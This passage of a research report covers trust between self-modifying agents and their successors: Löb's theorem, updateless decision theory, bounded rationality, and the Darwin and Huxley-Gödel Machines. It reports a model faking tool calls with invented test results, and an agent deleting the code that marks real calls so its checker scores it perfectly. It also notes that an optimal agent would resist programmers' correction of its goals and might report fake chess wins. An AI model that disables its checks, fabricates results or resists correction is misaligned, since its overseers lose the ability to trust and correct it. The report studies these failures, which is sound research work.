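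Schmidhuber's answers to common questions address the first difficulty but don't resolve it. He says later rewrites won't be destructive because the machine makes the first one only if it is provably useful, taking all later rewrites into account. That is correct if the axioms are sound, but Fallenstein and Soares object that the machine may be unable to find such a proof. Schmidhuber gives the example of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, which he thinks may be easy to justify. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, so the machine would still need to trust its later proofs, unless it spent the saved time on something else.

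Schmidhuber says that the machine ignores improvements it cannot prove, and that people would have no fundamental advantage over it on undecidable questions in general. The Löbian obstacle seems to be an exception, because a person who believes that the axioms are sound can justify a successor that the machine cannot. The person could add that belief to the machine's axioms, but the machine could not prove that the resulting stronger theory is sound.

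Schmidhuber's group knew of the problem. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in the group, was building a Gödel machine and consulting MIRI about it. In Muehlhauser's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), he lists the implications of Löb's theorem among the "possible theoretical hurdles" that remain. He thought the technical problem of letting a program inspect and change itself at any time had been solved. His system offered about 50 million opportunities a second to do so, but this gives a program no additional grounds for trusting the result.

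### When the best successor has no proof

A program is boundedly optimal if it achieves the most possible on a given machine. An agent with a suggester and a verifier accepts an action if the action is provably no worse than a default. These standards can lead to different successors, as the example with breakdowns shows.

| Choice | Actual value | Can the agent prove that it is no worse than the default? |
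|---|---|---|
| Leave the old code in place (the default) | 0.60 | Yes |
| Successor that always uses its fallback policy | 0.65 | Yes |
| Successor of the agent's own kind that responds well | 0.83 | No, because step 4 is missing |
| Successor that responds badly | 0.11 | No |

The agent can install the second option but must reject the third, which is the best. A designing program that installs the third option would achieve 0.83, so the proof-based agent is not bounded-optimal here. The rule that protects the agent from the successor worth 0.11 also excludes the one worth 0.83, because the agent has no proof for either.

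The rule may also be too weak. If the fallback policy is to do nothing, any action provably no worse than doing nothing will pass. An agent whose suggester always reports failure satisfies the guarantee and never improves. How close the agent comes to the best program depends on its fallback policy and suggester, which someone still has to choose.

Limited time makes it harder to prove that a successor is safe. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a realistic Gödel machine cannot benefit from an improvement if the proof needs more time or memory than the machine has. Under bounded optimality, the time a program spends looking for proofs counts against it. If a useful proof takes an hour to find and the deadline is in ten minutes, a program that never looks for it will do better than one that does.

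How much an agent loses by requiring proof depends on what it knows without proof. Suppose it has to choose between the safe successor worth 0.65 and an unproven one worth either 0.83 or 0.11. The unproven successor has the higher expected value if its probability of being the good one is above 0.75. At a probability of 0.9, its expected value is about 0.76, and the agent gives up about 0.11 by insisting on proof. But if the good outcome were worth only 0.66, the agent would need to be more than 98% sure before taking the risk. Requiring proof is most reasonable when an unproven successor offers a small gain and could do great harm.

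## Trusting a successor by expected utility instead of proof

An agent that gives an unproven successor a 0.9 chance of being the good one is comparing expected utilities instead of looking for a proof. This may let it avoid the Löbian obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might then expect its successor to judge well without first proving that all the successor's judgements are true. But Armstrong did not show that such an agent would trust its successor.

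Self-reference causes problems for probabilities too. Let G be the sentence "The agent gives G a probability below 1", and suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives G a probability of 0.8, it knows that G is true and should give it 1. If it gives G a probability of 1, it knows that G is false and should give it 0, which makes G true again. In 2013, Paul Christiano and three co-authors, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, found a way to avoid this. Their agent knows each of its probabilities to within any margin above zero, but not exactly. It gives G a probability of 1 but believes that this probability is below 1 by less than any amount one could name, so it has no reason to change it.

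*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this approach a partial way around the Löbian obstacle. It is partial because a version of the procrastination paradox, in which each decision to wait relies on the next one, still arises. Demski and colleagues add that the system is not computationally feasible.

A related device is the reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a machine that queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output a 1, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random, with probability one half each. This makes self-reference consistent, but an agent with such an oracle could look up its successor's actions in advance. That abandons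 the Vingean principle that a designer has to trust a successor it cannot predict.

### When an agent would leave a later decision alone

Demski and colleagues define trust by an agent's preferences rather than by proof. One agent, the trustor, can change a decision that another agent, the trustee, will make. The trustor trusts the trustee if it does not prefer to make the change. The two may be the same agent at different times, and a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its own later decisions. Trust also depends on which changes are possible. A trustor that prefers not to switch the trustee off might still prefer to rewrite its code.

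The definition applies to people too. A person trusts an AI if they would not want to change any of its decisions. An AI that trusts people in this sense does not want to interfere when they try to shut it down.

The standard decision theories fail this test. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and refusing is worth $0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that decides using what it now knows will refuse. Before the flip, it would want to change that later decision, so it does not trust itself.

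An agent with a faulty decision theory can wrongly approve of its later decisions, and so fail to adopt a better theory even when it can modify itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example for causal decision theory, which values an action only by what the action causes. A rogue researcher inspects the agent's original source code to work out whether the agent would give in to a demand for money. Nothing the agent does now can cause that original code to behave differently, so the agent sees no benefit in making itself refuse such demands. It leaves the weakness in place, both in itself and in any successor it would choose to build.

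### Choosing a whole policy at once

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, doesn't need to commit in advance. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations, so it pays Omega the $10. This suggests that UDT should tile, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem showing this before theirs.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, considers one decision at a time. On making observation o, the agent chooses

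argmax over a of E(u | the agent responds to o with a),

where E is the expected utility according to the probabilities it started with, its prior. This rule can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives a probability of q to its other choice being green, pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is below ⅓, and an agent that expects itself to press red may do so both times.

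Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies and picks the best. Here that means green both times.

To find out whether either version tiles, Demski and colleagues need to compare an agent that modifies itself with one that does not. They do this using an effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour as the self-modifying agent without any modification. For example, a robot might rewire itself on Monday so that it presses green on Tuesday, whatever it would otherwise have decided. Under the effective policy, the robot only pretends to rewire itself on Monday, and on Tuesday it chooses to press green.

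Their main assumption, Policy Fairness, is that a policy and its effective policy always have the same value. Rewards may depend on what an agent does, but not on how it comes to do it. An environment that penalized agents for running on a particular kind of processor would violate this assumption. Some assumption like this is necessary because an environment could otherwise penalize every agent that tiles.

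It follows almost immediately that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification (Theorem 1). For any such policy, the agent's list also contains the effective policy, which involves no self-modification and has the same value.

Much like Russell and Subramanian's external designer, a UDT 1.1 agent chooses once from a complete list before anything happens, and the time it spends choosing does not count against it. It is even better placed than the designer, because its list contains every policy, including those that no machine could carry out in time. Demski and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves.

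That difference matters for Policy Fairness. A slow machine might press the right button on Tuesday only because it worked out the answer on Monday and wired it in. Under the effective policy, the machine would have to reach the same answer on Tuesday without the wiring, and it may be unable to do that before the deadline. Theorem 1 leaves out saving computation, which is one of the best reasons for a limited agent to modify itself.

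Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied for a different reason. A single maximisation fixes the whole policy, so the agent does not make separate decisions, one of which could depend on trusting another. Repeating the calculation at each decision would not help, since the agent still would not be reasoning about other versions of itself. They also think nobody could build a powerful agent this way, because real agents have to do new thinking in new situations.

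### One decision at a time

UDT 1.0 is more promising, because it makes each decision while uncertain about the others. But the two-button problem gives it a reason to modify itself, since a robot that expects to press red on Tuesday might do better by hard-wiring itself to press green. Theorem 2 excludes such problems with an assumption called Policy Coordination, which requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions, judged separately, is at least as good as what the agent does in that situation. An agent that presses red both times violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but each green press looks worse separately because the agent expects the other press to be red.

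If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, its effective policy would be worth as much as its actual one, and by Policy Coordination the harmless imitation would be at least as good as the self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying too, since the agent trusts itself only because they assumed, without justification, that it believes its own decisions are good.

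Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion by having the agent reason about how it decides. It replaces both earlier assumptions with five new ones:

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless imitation, given that the agent would make the new response anyway.
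- Faith in Joint Argmax: take the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent expects at least as much utility from "I will make whichever later response belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew which response that was.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later response it would pick separately is the one that belongs to the best pair. An earlier version of the theorem needed a stronger assumption, that knowing one response never changes which response is best elsewhere.
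- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will do as a result.

For example, suppose the robot can do A or B on Monday and x or y on Tuesday, and expects the following utilities:

| | x on Tuesday | y on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| A on Monday | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B on Monday | 0.4 | 0.5 |

It can also rewire itself in a way that looks like A and forces y on Tuesday. The proof shows that this is no better than an ordinary action:

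1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth the same as doing A when Tuesday's response will be y anyway, which is 0.8.
2. No pair of responses is worth more than the best pair, so rewiring is worth at most as much as the best pair. Here both are worth 0.8.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects at least 0.8 if it does A and then makes whichever Tuesday response belongs to the best pair.
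4. By Action Coordination, that response is also the one it would pick on Tuesday by considering Tuesday's choice separately.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot is already certain that it will pick this response. So it expects at least 0.8 from simply doing A.

From step 3 onwards, the robot doesn't need to know that Tuesday's response will be y. It refers to the response only by how it will make the choice, as the Vingean principle requires. This improves on Theorem 2 because the robot's reason for leaving Tuesday's decision alone is a fact about its own decision procedure.

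### What the robot has to know about Tuesday

The proof relies heavily on Faith in Joint Argmax, an assumption that is easy to violate. Suppose the robot has the estimates in the table but thinks there is a 10% chance that Tuesday's calculation will pick x. Doing A and leaving Tuesday open is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, and rewiring is worth 0.8, so the robot prefers to rewire itself.

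To avoid this, the robot must value its future choice as highly as if it already knew the result. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A designer will rarely know this so exactly about a more capable successor.

The assumption also sets only a lower limit, so an overconfident agent can satisfy it. If the robot is certain that Tuesday's calculation will pick y, it expects 0.8 and does not rewire itself. If the calculation actually picks x half the time, the robot gets only 0.7 on average and would have done better to rewire. The theorem uses the agent's own expected utilities, so it gives conditions for an agent to be content with its later decisions. Anyone else can rely on those decisions only if the agent's estimates are also accurate.

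Limited Self-Modification is just as restrictive. The theorem allows only one response to change at a time, but a successor with a new program may respond differently to almost every observation. Demski and colleagues call this restriction obviously severe and expect that others could relax it considerably. But they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent cannot see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

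An agent that always takes the best action according to its own prior has nothing to gain from a successor that thinks better. Demski and colleagues do not include hardware among the properties that need to tile, so in principle the agent could move to a faster machine and keep its decision rule. But their theorems do not cover that kind of action. They give conditions for leaving a program unchanged, while a designer also needs to know when to replace one.

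The paper presents its theorems as mathematical sketches. Demski wrote it for ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment that first met in 2024. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers assigned reviewers to papers at random, often outside their expertise.

*Communication & Trust*, Demski's follow-up paper for the 2025 conference, relaxes one unrealistic assumption of the theorems. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*, the earlier paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. In the later paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, which is closer to an embedded agent's situation. Demski calls the result an incremental improvement, and in *Research Reflections* writes that the paper "leaves much to be desired".

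Work on the proof-based approach has continued. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program cannot prove itself safe, but a small change restores its trust in itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open question how requirements like these would hold up in systems based on language models, as those systems revise and reuse their own methods of improvement over many updates.

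### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

The robot that doubted Tuesday's calculation was uncertain about something that followed from its own code. Demski and colleagues regard this computational uncertainty as the problem a realistic tiling theorem has to solve. They start from logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016.

A traditional argument for the laws of probability uses bets. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to both a claim and its denial. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they are certain to lose 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the argument is that rational probabilities never allow one.

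The argument assumes that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, which is hard to apply to computational uncertainty. A bookmaker who has calculated a certain digit of π can always win money from someone who has not, even if the loser was rational. Logical induction therefore requires something weaker, roughly that nobody can keep making money from the reasoner with a strategy that is simple to describe and easy to compute.

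This gives some meaning to numbers like the chess spectator's 0.2 for a sacrifice that the spectator could not analyse. Suppose the spectator gives every such sacrifice a probability of 0.2, but a quick check would reveal one type that is nearly always sound. A bettor who bought tickets on that type would keep making a profit. A logical inductor might make any finite number of mistakes, but it would eventually raise its probability for sacrifices of that type, even if it never analysed one to the end.

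Those early mistakes are a serious problem for UDT. A UDT agent acts on its prior, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. An agent that followed the policy it would have committed to at that stage would be bound by more or less arbitrary judgements.

Demski and colleagues use another version of counterfactual mugging to show what they want instead. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice flips before deciding whether to pay. Let h be its estimate of the probability of heads after those flips. If Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do after seeing the same practice flips, the agent should use what it has learned. Paying is then worth −10h + 100(1 − h), which is positive when h is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen,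 the agent should ignore them and pay, just as with a fair coin. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own further thinking like the practice flips, using the results unless it has a good reason not to.

They do not yet know how to build such an agent. One difficulty is saying what an agent observes when it thinks. The natural answer is its complete new set of probabilities, but a sentence listing them all is far longer than any the agent has so far given a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long sentences that make each change of mind equivalent to learning a new fact. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules, with a few others, would be enough for a better tiling theorem.

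Even without computational uncertainty, a UDT agent has to get its prior from somewhere. Demski calls this "a real cost of UDT" in *Coherent Care* and asks which mathematical truths the prior should contain. An embedded designer that uses UDT therefore depends on whoever supplied its prior.

### Learning what one's choices are worth

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer take a more practical approach. Their bounded rational inductive agent faces a long series of decisions. For each one, it picks an option and estimates the reward, while competing hypotheses recommend other options and predict their rewards. In the long run, the agent's rewards must average at least as much as its estimates. If a hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent expects from its own choice, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis unless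 the options it recommends repeatedly yield less than predicted.

Suppose the robot's series of decisions has the values in the table, and it currently earns 0.6. One hypothesis is that choosing A and then y would earn it at least 0.79. The robot tests this from time to time and gets 0.8 on average, which supports the hypothesis. The robot must eventually expect at least 0.79 from its own choices. Its average reward must also be at least as high as its estimates, so it has to start earning at least 0.79 on average.

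A designer with limited computing power could use this standard without working out everything that follows from what it knows, because it learns from rewards which options are good. The standard also rules out the overconfident robot that keeps expecting 0.8 and getting 0.7. But it applies only to long series of decisions with feedback and gives no guarantee for any particular decision.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* combines these agents with Theorem 3. It is a note on the personal website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student who also does alignment research. The note first weakens Faith in Joint Argmax so that the agent may undervalue its future choice by up to ε. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and it shows that the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. In the example of the robot that gave x a 10% chance, ε is 0.02, which is exactly how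 much better rewiring looked.

Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure may also hold only approximately. The note shows that the resulting errors only add, so errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 give a preference for self-modification of at most 0.04.

The errors also shrink with experience. If a bounded rational inductive agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision, its average loss compared with always choosing the best pair approaches zero. If the best pair is better than every other pair by at least Δ, the share of wrong choices is at most the average loss divided by Δ. In the table, Δ is 0.2, so an average loss of 0.002 means the robot chooses wrongly at most 1% of the time.

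Every quantity in the final bound is one of the agent's own estimates, and the agent acts on them without having to judge their reliability. This avoids an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. The argument that the estimates become reliable still comes from outside the agent.

### Bounded optimality or exploration

The last condition on the environment is that what the agent does on Monday must not be correlated with what it does on Tuesday. Suppose A is worth 0.9 with x and 0.2 with y, while B is worth 0.8 with x and 0.1 with y. A is better than B in both cases. But if the agent believes that A always goes with y and B always goes with x, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B.

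The note offers two ways to do without this condition. One is to accept what it calls bounded optimality. The agent uses its own estimates to check whether the action it actually takes on Monday is the best match for every possible response on Tuesday. The tiling result then holds for all pairs of decisions that pass this check, and the agent can find the best of them, though a pair that fails may be better.

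This standard is weaker than Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, because the agent settles for the best option among those that pass a check it can carry out. But an embedded designer could actually apply it.

The other way is for the agent to explore, by committing to try every combination of responses again and again, but less and less often. It then learns the value of each combination directly, so the tiling result no longer depends on how its actions are correlated. It can do this without trying any irreversible self-modification. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, the robot can learn what rewiring would be worth by pretending to rewire itself on Monday and choosing y on Tuesday.

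A successor with a new program is harder to imitate. If its advantage is finding better moves, the predecessor cannot learn what those moves are worth by making them itself. The note does not cover this case. It still restricts a self-modification to changing one response, and it assumes that the same system of probabilities continues afterwards. It leaves open what happens when a successor forms its own probabilities.

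Its guarantees also concern averages over an unlimited series of decisions whose typical rewards stay the same. An agent that chose wrongly in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would have made only six mistakes by round 1,000,000, and its average loss would still approach zero. This is good enough for sorting letters, but installing a bad successor may end the series, leaving no later rounds to make up for the mistake.

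## Designers that test their successors and make mistakes

A designer can recover from a bad choice of successor only while it is still in control. Once it hands over control, the successor makes the next choice, and any fault in the successor's judgement carries over into later choices. The theory of such chains starts with an agent that makes no mistakes.

### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

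In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study an agent that chooses, on every step, both an action in the world and the policy it will follow on the next step, which may be its present one. It can also change its policy indirectly, by giving itself a new utility function.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games. After the change, every move would look equally good to it, and it would win only 10%. Whether it types the command depends on how it judges the future.

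| Way of judging | Value per game of changing nothing | Value per game of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: uses the utility function it will have at the time | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant: uses its present utility function and assumes its present policy will continue | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic: uses its present utility function and predicts what the new policy will do | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a change is optimal for this agent whatever its history, and they warn that afterwards it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may ruin itself by accident. Agents that treat themselves as unaffected by their actions, like Alexei at his video game, are typically ignorant in this sense.

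Everitt and colleagues prove their main theorem for the realistic agent, which leaves its utility function alone. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts is also optimal in the situations the agent reaches. A new policy that would act worse than the present one after some possible observation has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent would not choose it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to the one after it. The theorem covers every optimal agent, however it breaks ties, whereas an earlier proposition in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain.

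Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic standard is the expected utility the agent will actually get. The theorem also leaves out most of an embedded designer's difficulties. Its agent knows what each change to itself would do and takes no time to choose. It gains nothing from self-modification, because its later policies are exactly as good as its first, whereas a limited designer wants a successor because its own policy is not optimal.

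"Harmless" here means harmless by the utility function the agent started with. If its programmers got that function wrong and try to correct it, the realistic agent will resist. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. It may also remove any tendency to explore that its programmers gave it, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. It won't rewrite its utility function, but the theorem does not rule out that it will hack the chess program to report wins that never happened.

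### An agent that chooses almost perfectly

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep this model but drop the assumption of perfect rationality. Their agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 on each step and gives each step γ times the weight of the one before. With γ = 0.9, the most it can expect from any point onwards is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. They consider four ways in which the agent can fall short:

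- It chooses imperfectly, so that the value of its plan may be up to ε below the best.
- Its utility function is wrong by up to ε on each step.
- Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε.
- It is too impatient, meaning that its γ is lower than it should be.

The formulas give an upper limit on the future utility the agent may be losing by a given step. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limits for the first three are as follows.

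| Shortcoming | Step 1 | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Inaccurate utility function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Inaccurate probabilities | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Only imperfect choice gets worse with time, and by step 67 the agent can lose everything. This happens because the agent discounts future losses. On step 1, it gives a loss on step 50 only 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%, of its full weight, so an agent that may overlook a loss of 0.01 now may also overlook one of 1.75 on step 50. In general, it may overlook a loss of up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹ on step t, capped at the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ).

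Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. In one possible sequence of policies, each policy installs the next. The first 66 act perfectly, and the rest do nothing useful. At step 1, this sequence is worth 0.0096 less than the best possible one, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may start it.

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function avoids this problem because it judges every successor by that same function. It rejects any successor that looks worse by that function, so its error stays the same size, though it can still be large. By the formula for impatience, an agent that uses γ = 0.9 when the right value is 0.99 may lose about 87 out of a possible 100, because it would accept a worthless future for a few good steps now.

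I have one reservation about blaming self-modification for the growing loss, because a fixed program could also act well for 66 steps and then stop if its policy depends on how much time has passed. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with one that stays within ε of the best in every situation it meets, which is a stronger assumption than being within ε at the start. Self-modification does make that assumption harder to maintain. An agent that makes a fresh, nearly optimal choice at every step cannot drift far, but if it can replace the process that makes those choices, a single choice that looks nearly optimal may remove that safeguard.

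The result matters only to someone who cares about step 67 more than the agent does. Tětek and colleagues think programmers are likely to, since they often add discounting to make a calculation manageable and not because they value the future less. They also describe a worst case, in which the agent can modify itself without limit and nobody can correct it, and they don't claim that every such agent will do this badly. Still, imperfect choice is the shortcoming that results most directly from limited computing power. A designer that has not worked out which successor is better will sometimes pick the worse one, even if its utility function and information are perfect.

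### Losing one per cent per generation

Mistakes can also accumulate without any discounting. In an example constructed for this report, each successor keeps 99% of its designer's ability to serve the original goal, and nobody repairs the loss. After n generations, 0.99ⁿ of the original ability remains, which is about 90% after 10 generations, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. To keep 90% after 100 generations, each generation could lose only about 0.1%.

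Russell and Subramanian proved a bound for learned designs that limits the loss from one act of design, and here each loss is small. The losses accumulate because each is measured against the previous generation, which has already lost something. A designer that still had a record of the original goal, and could tell how well a successor served it, could stop the decline at any point.

The designer would first have to notice the decline. Suppose it tests quality with tasks that the original agent solves half the time. A 1% loss lowers the success rate from 50% to 49.5%. If the two versions' results are independent, the designer needs about 80,000 tasks per version for that difference to be twice its standard error. With 200 tasks per version, a difference must be at least about 10 percentage points to meet the same threshold.

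The decline is easier to detect by comparing the newest version with the original than with its parent. After 25 generations the success rate is down to 39%, and a test of 200 tasks has a reasonable chance of detecting that drop. But if each generation is also 5% more capable, a test that measures only overall results will show a gain of almost 4% every time and won't reveal the loss.

### Trial instead of proof

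Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Giving a program an extra testing tool, for example, may help or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system instead makes a change and then tests the result.

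It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes, so a successor is the same model with different code around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
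2. The parent reviews the records of its own test performance and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included editing single lines instead of whole files and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

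Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the first agent did all the redesigning, and progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents were better designers as well as better programmers. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made further progress harder. The full system could go back to earlier versions. In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, an agent scored lower than its parent twice, in rounds 4 and 56, before scores rose past all earlier results.

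Because this designer keeps an archive, no child ever replaces the system that chooses among the children. An agent that rewrites itself has no such separate system. Human programmers wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping children, and the agents could not edit them, so in the terms of bounded optimality, part of the designer was still outside the agents. A single run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks, and that time does not count against the final agent's score.

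Some of the improvement carried over to conditions that the system had not used to select agents. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

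### A perfect score for hiding the evidence

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from faking tool use. During long tasks, it sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, without running the tool. The system's code marked every real tool call with special text. If that text appeared in the model's own writing, the model had faked a call, and the agent lost points.

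One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by detecting and removing false reports. Another scored the full 2 points after only two modifications, but it still had the fault. It had ignored explicit instructions and deleted the code that produced the marks, so the checker could not detect the fault. The checking code was hidden from the agents during this experiment, and Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more common when agents could read that code.

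This episode can be explained without assuming that the agent wanted to deceive anyone. A search that keeps high scorers will keep any change that raises the score, and disabling the detector was easier than fixing the fault. An outside designer can read the modified code and discard the agent, as Zhang and colleagues could, but a chain of designers that relied only on the score would have promoted it for its perfect result.

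Selection also makes honestly measured scores misleading. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% of the full set. A designer that picks the highest of many noisy scores will usually pick a candidate that was both good and lucky, so it should expect a lower score when it tests that candidate again.

### Good at the task or good at design

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores well on programming tasks is also good at improving itself, because self-improvement is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by looking at how well each agent's descendants performed. They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology, and measure an agent's promise as a designer by the best result its clade produces.

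Their system estimates this promise by pooling the test results of the whole clade. Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has attempted 60 tasks.

| | Agent's own passes | Children's passes | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 26 and 25 of 60 | 45% |
| B | 24 of 60 | 33 and 36 of 60 | 52% |

A search guided by each agent's own score would tend to build on A, the better programmer, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to build on B, which has produced better programmers than A has. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing agents from creating new ones, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing and return to an older agent.

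On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the measure that guides the Darwin Gödel Machine had a correlation of only 0.28 with the best results among an agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.44 for the measure used by SICA, another self-improving coding agent, and 0.78 for the pooled estimate. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left the branch with the best descendant out of the pooled estimate. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without weighting, the pooled estimate's correlation on these tasks was only slightly higher than that of SICA's measure, at 0.51 to 0.44, but on Polyglot it was much higher with or without weighting.

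Both machines started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computation is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved its first agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the resulting agent solved 40.1% and the first agent solved 34.8%.

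A designer can judge a successor on task performance alone if that successor will never design anything. If the successor will choose the next one, its value also includes the value of the agent it chooses, just as a program's value in Orseau and Ring's formula includes the value of the program it passes control to. This second part matters more when more generations are still to come. A predecessor that looks only at task scores may then choose A, and every later generation inherits the weaker designer.

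An embedded designer may not be able to use the pooled estimate. To learn that B is the better parent, the system had to let both agents produce children and keep the right to discard them all. A designer that is about to give up control has to judge its successor's ability to design before the successor has any descendants. The estimate also uses the same tests for every generation, so a clade that had learned to cheat on them would look especially promising.

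Wang and colleagues prove that knowing each agent's true promise would be enough to make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, and that the Gödel machine uses no resources to find its proofs. These assumptions fit a laboratory with a designer outside it, but none of them holds for an agent that has to gain utility while it redesigns itself.

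In later work, agents control more of the design process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a progression from proof in the Gödel machine to testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and then to systems that can also edit their own procedure for making modifications. In one of these, *Hyperagents* (2026), agents added ways to measure their own performance and to pass knowledge between generations, without being told to.

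### AI systems as designers in late 2026

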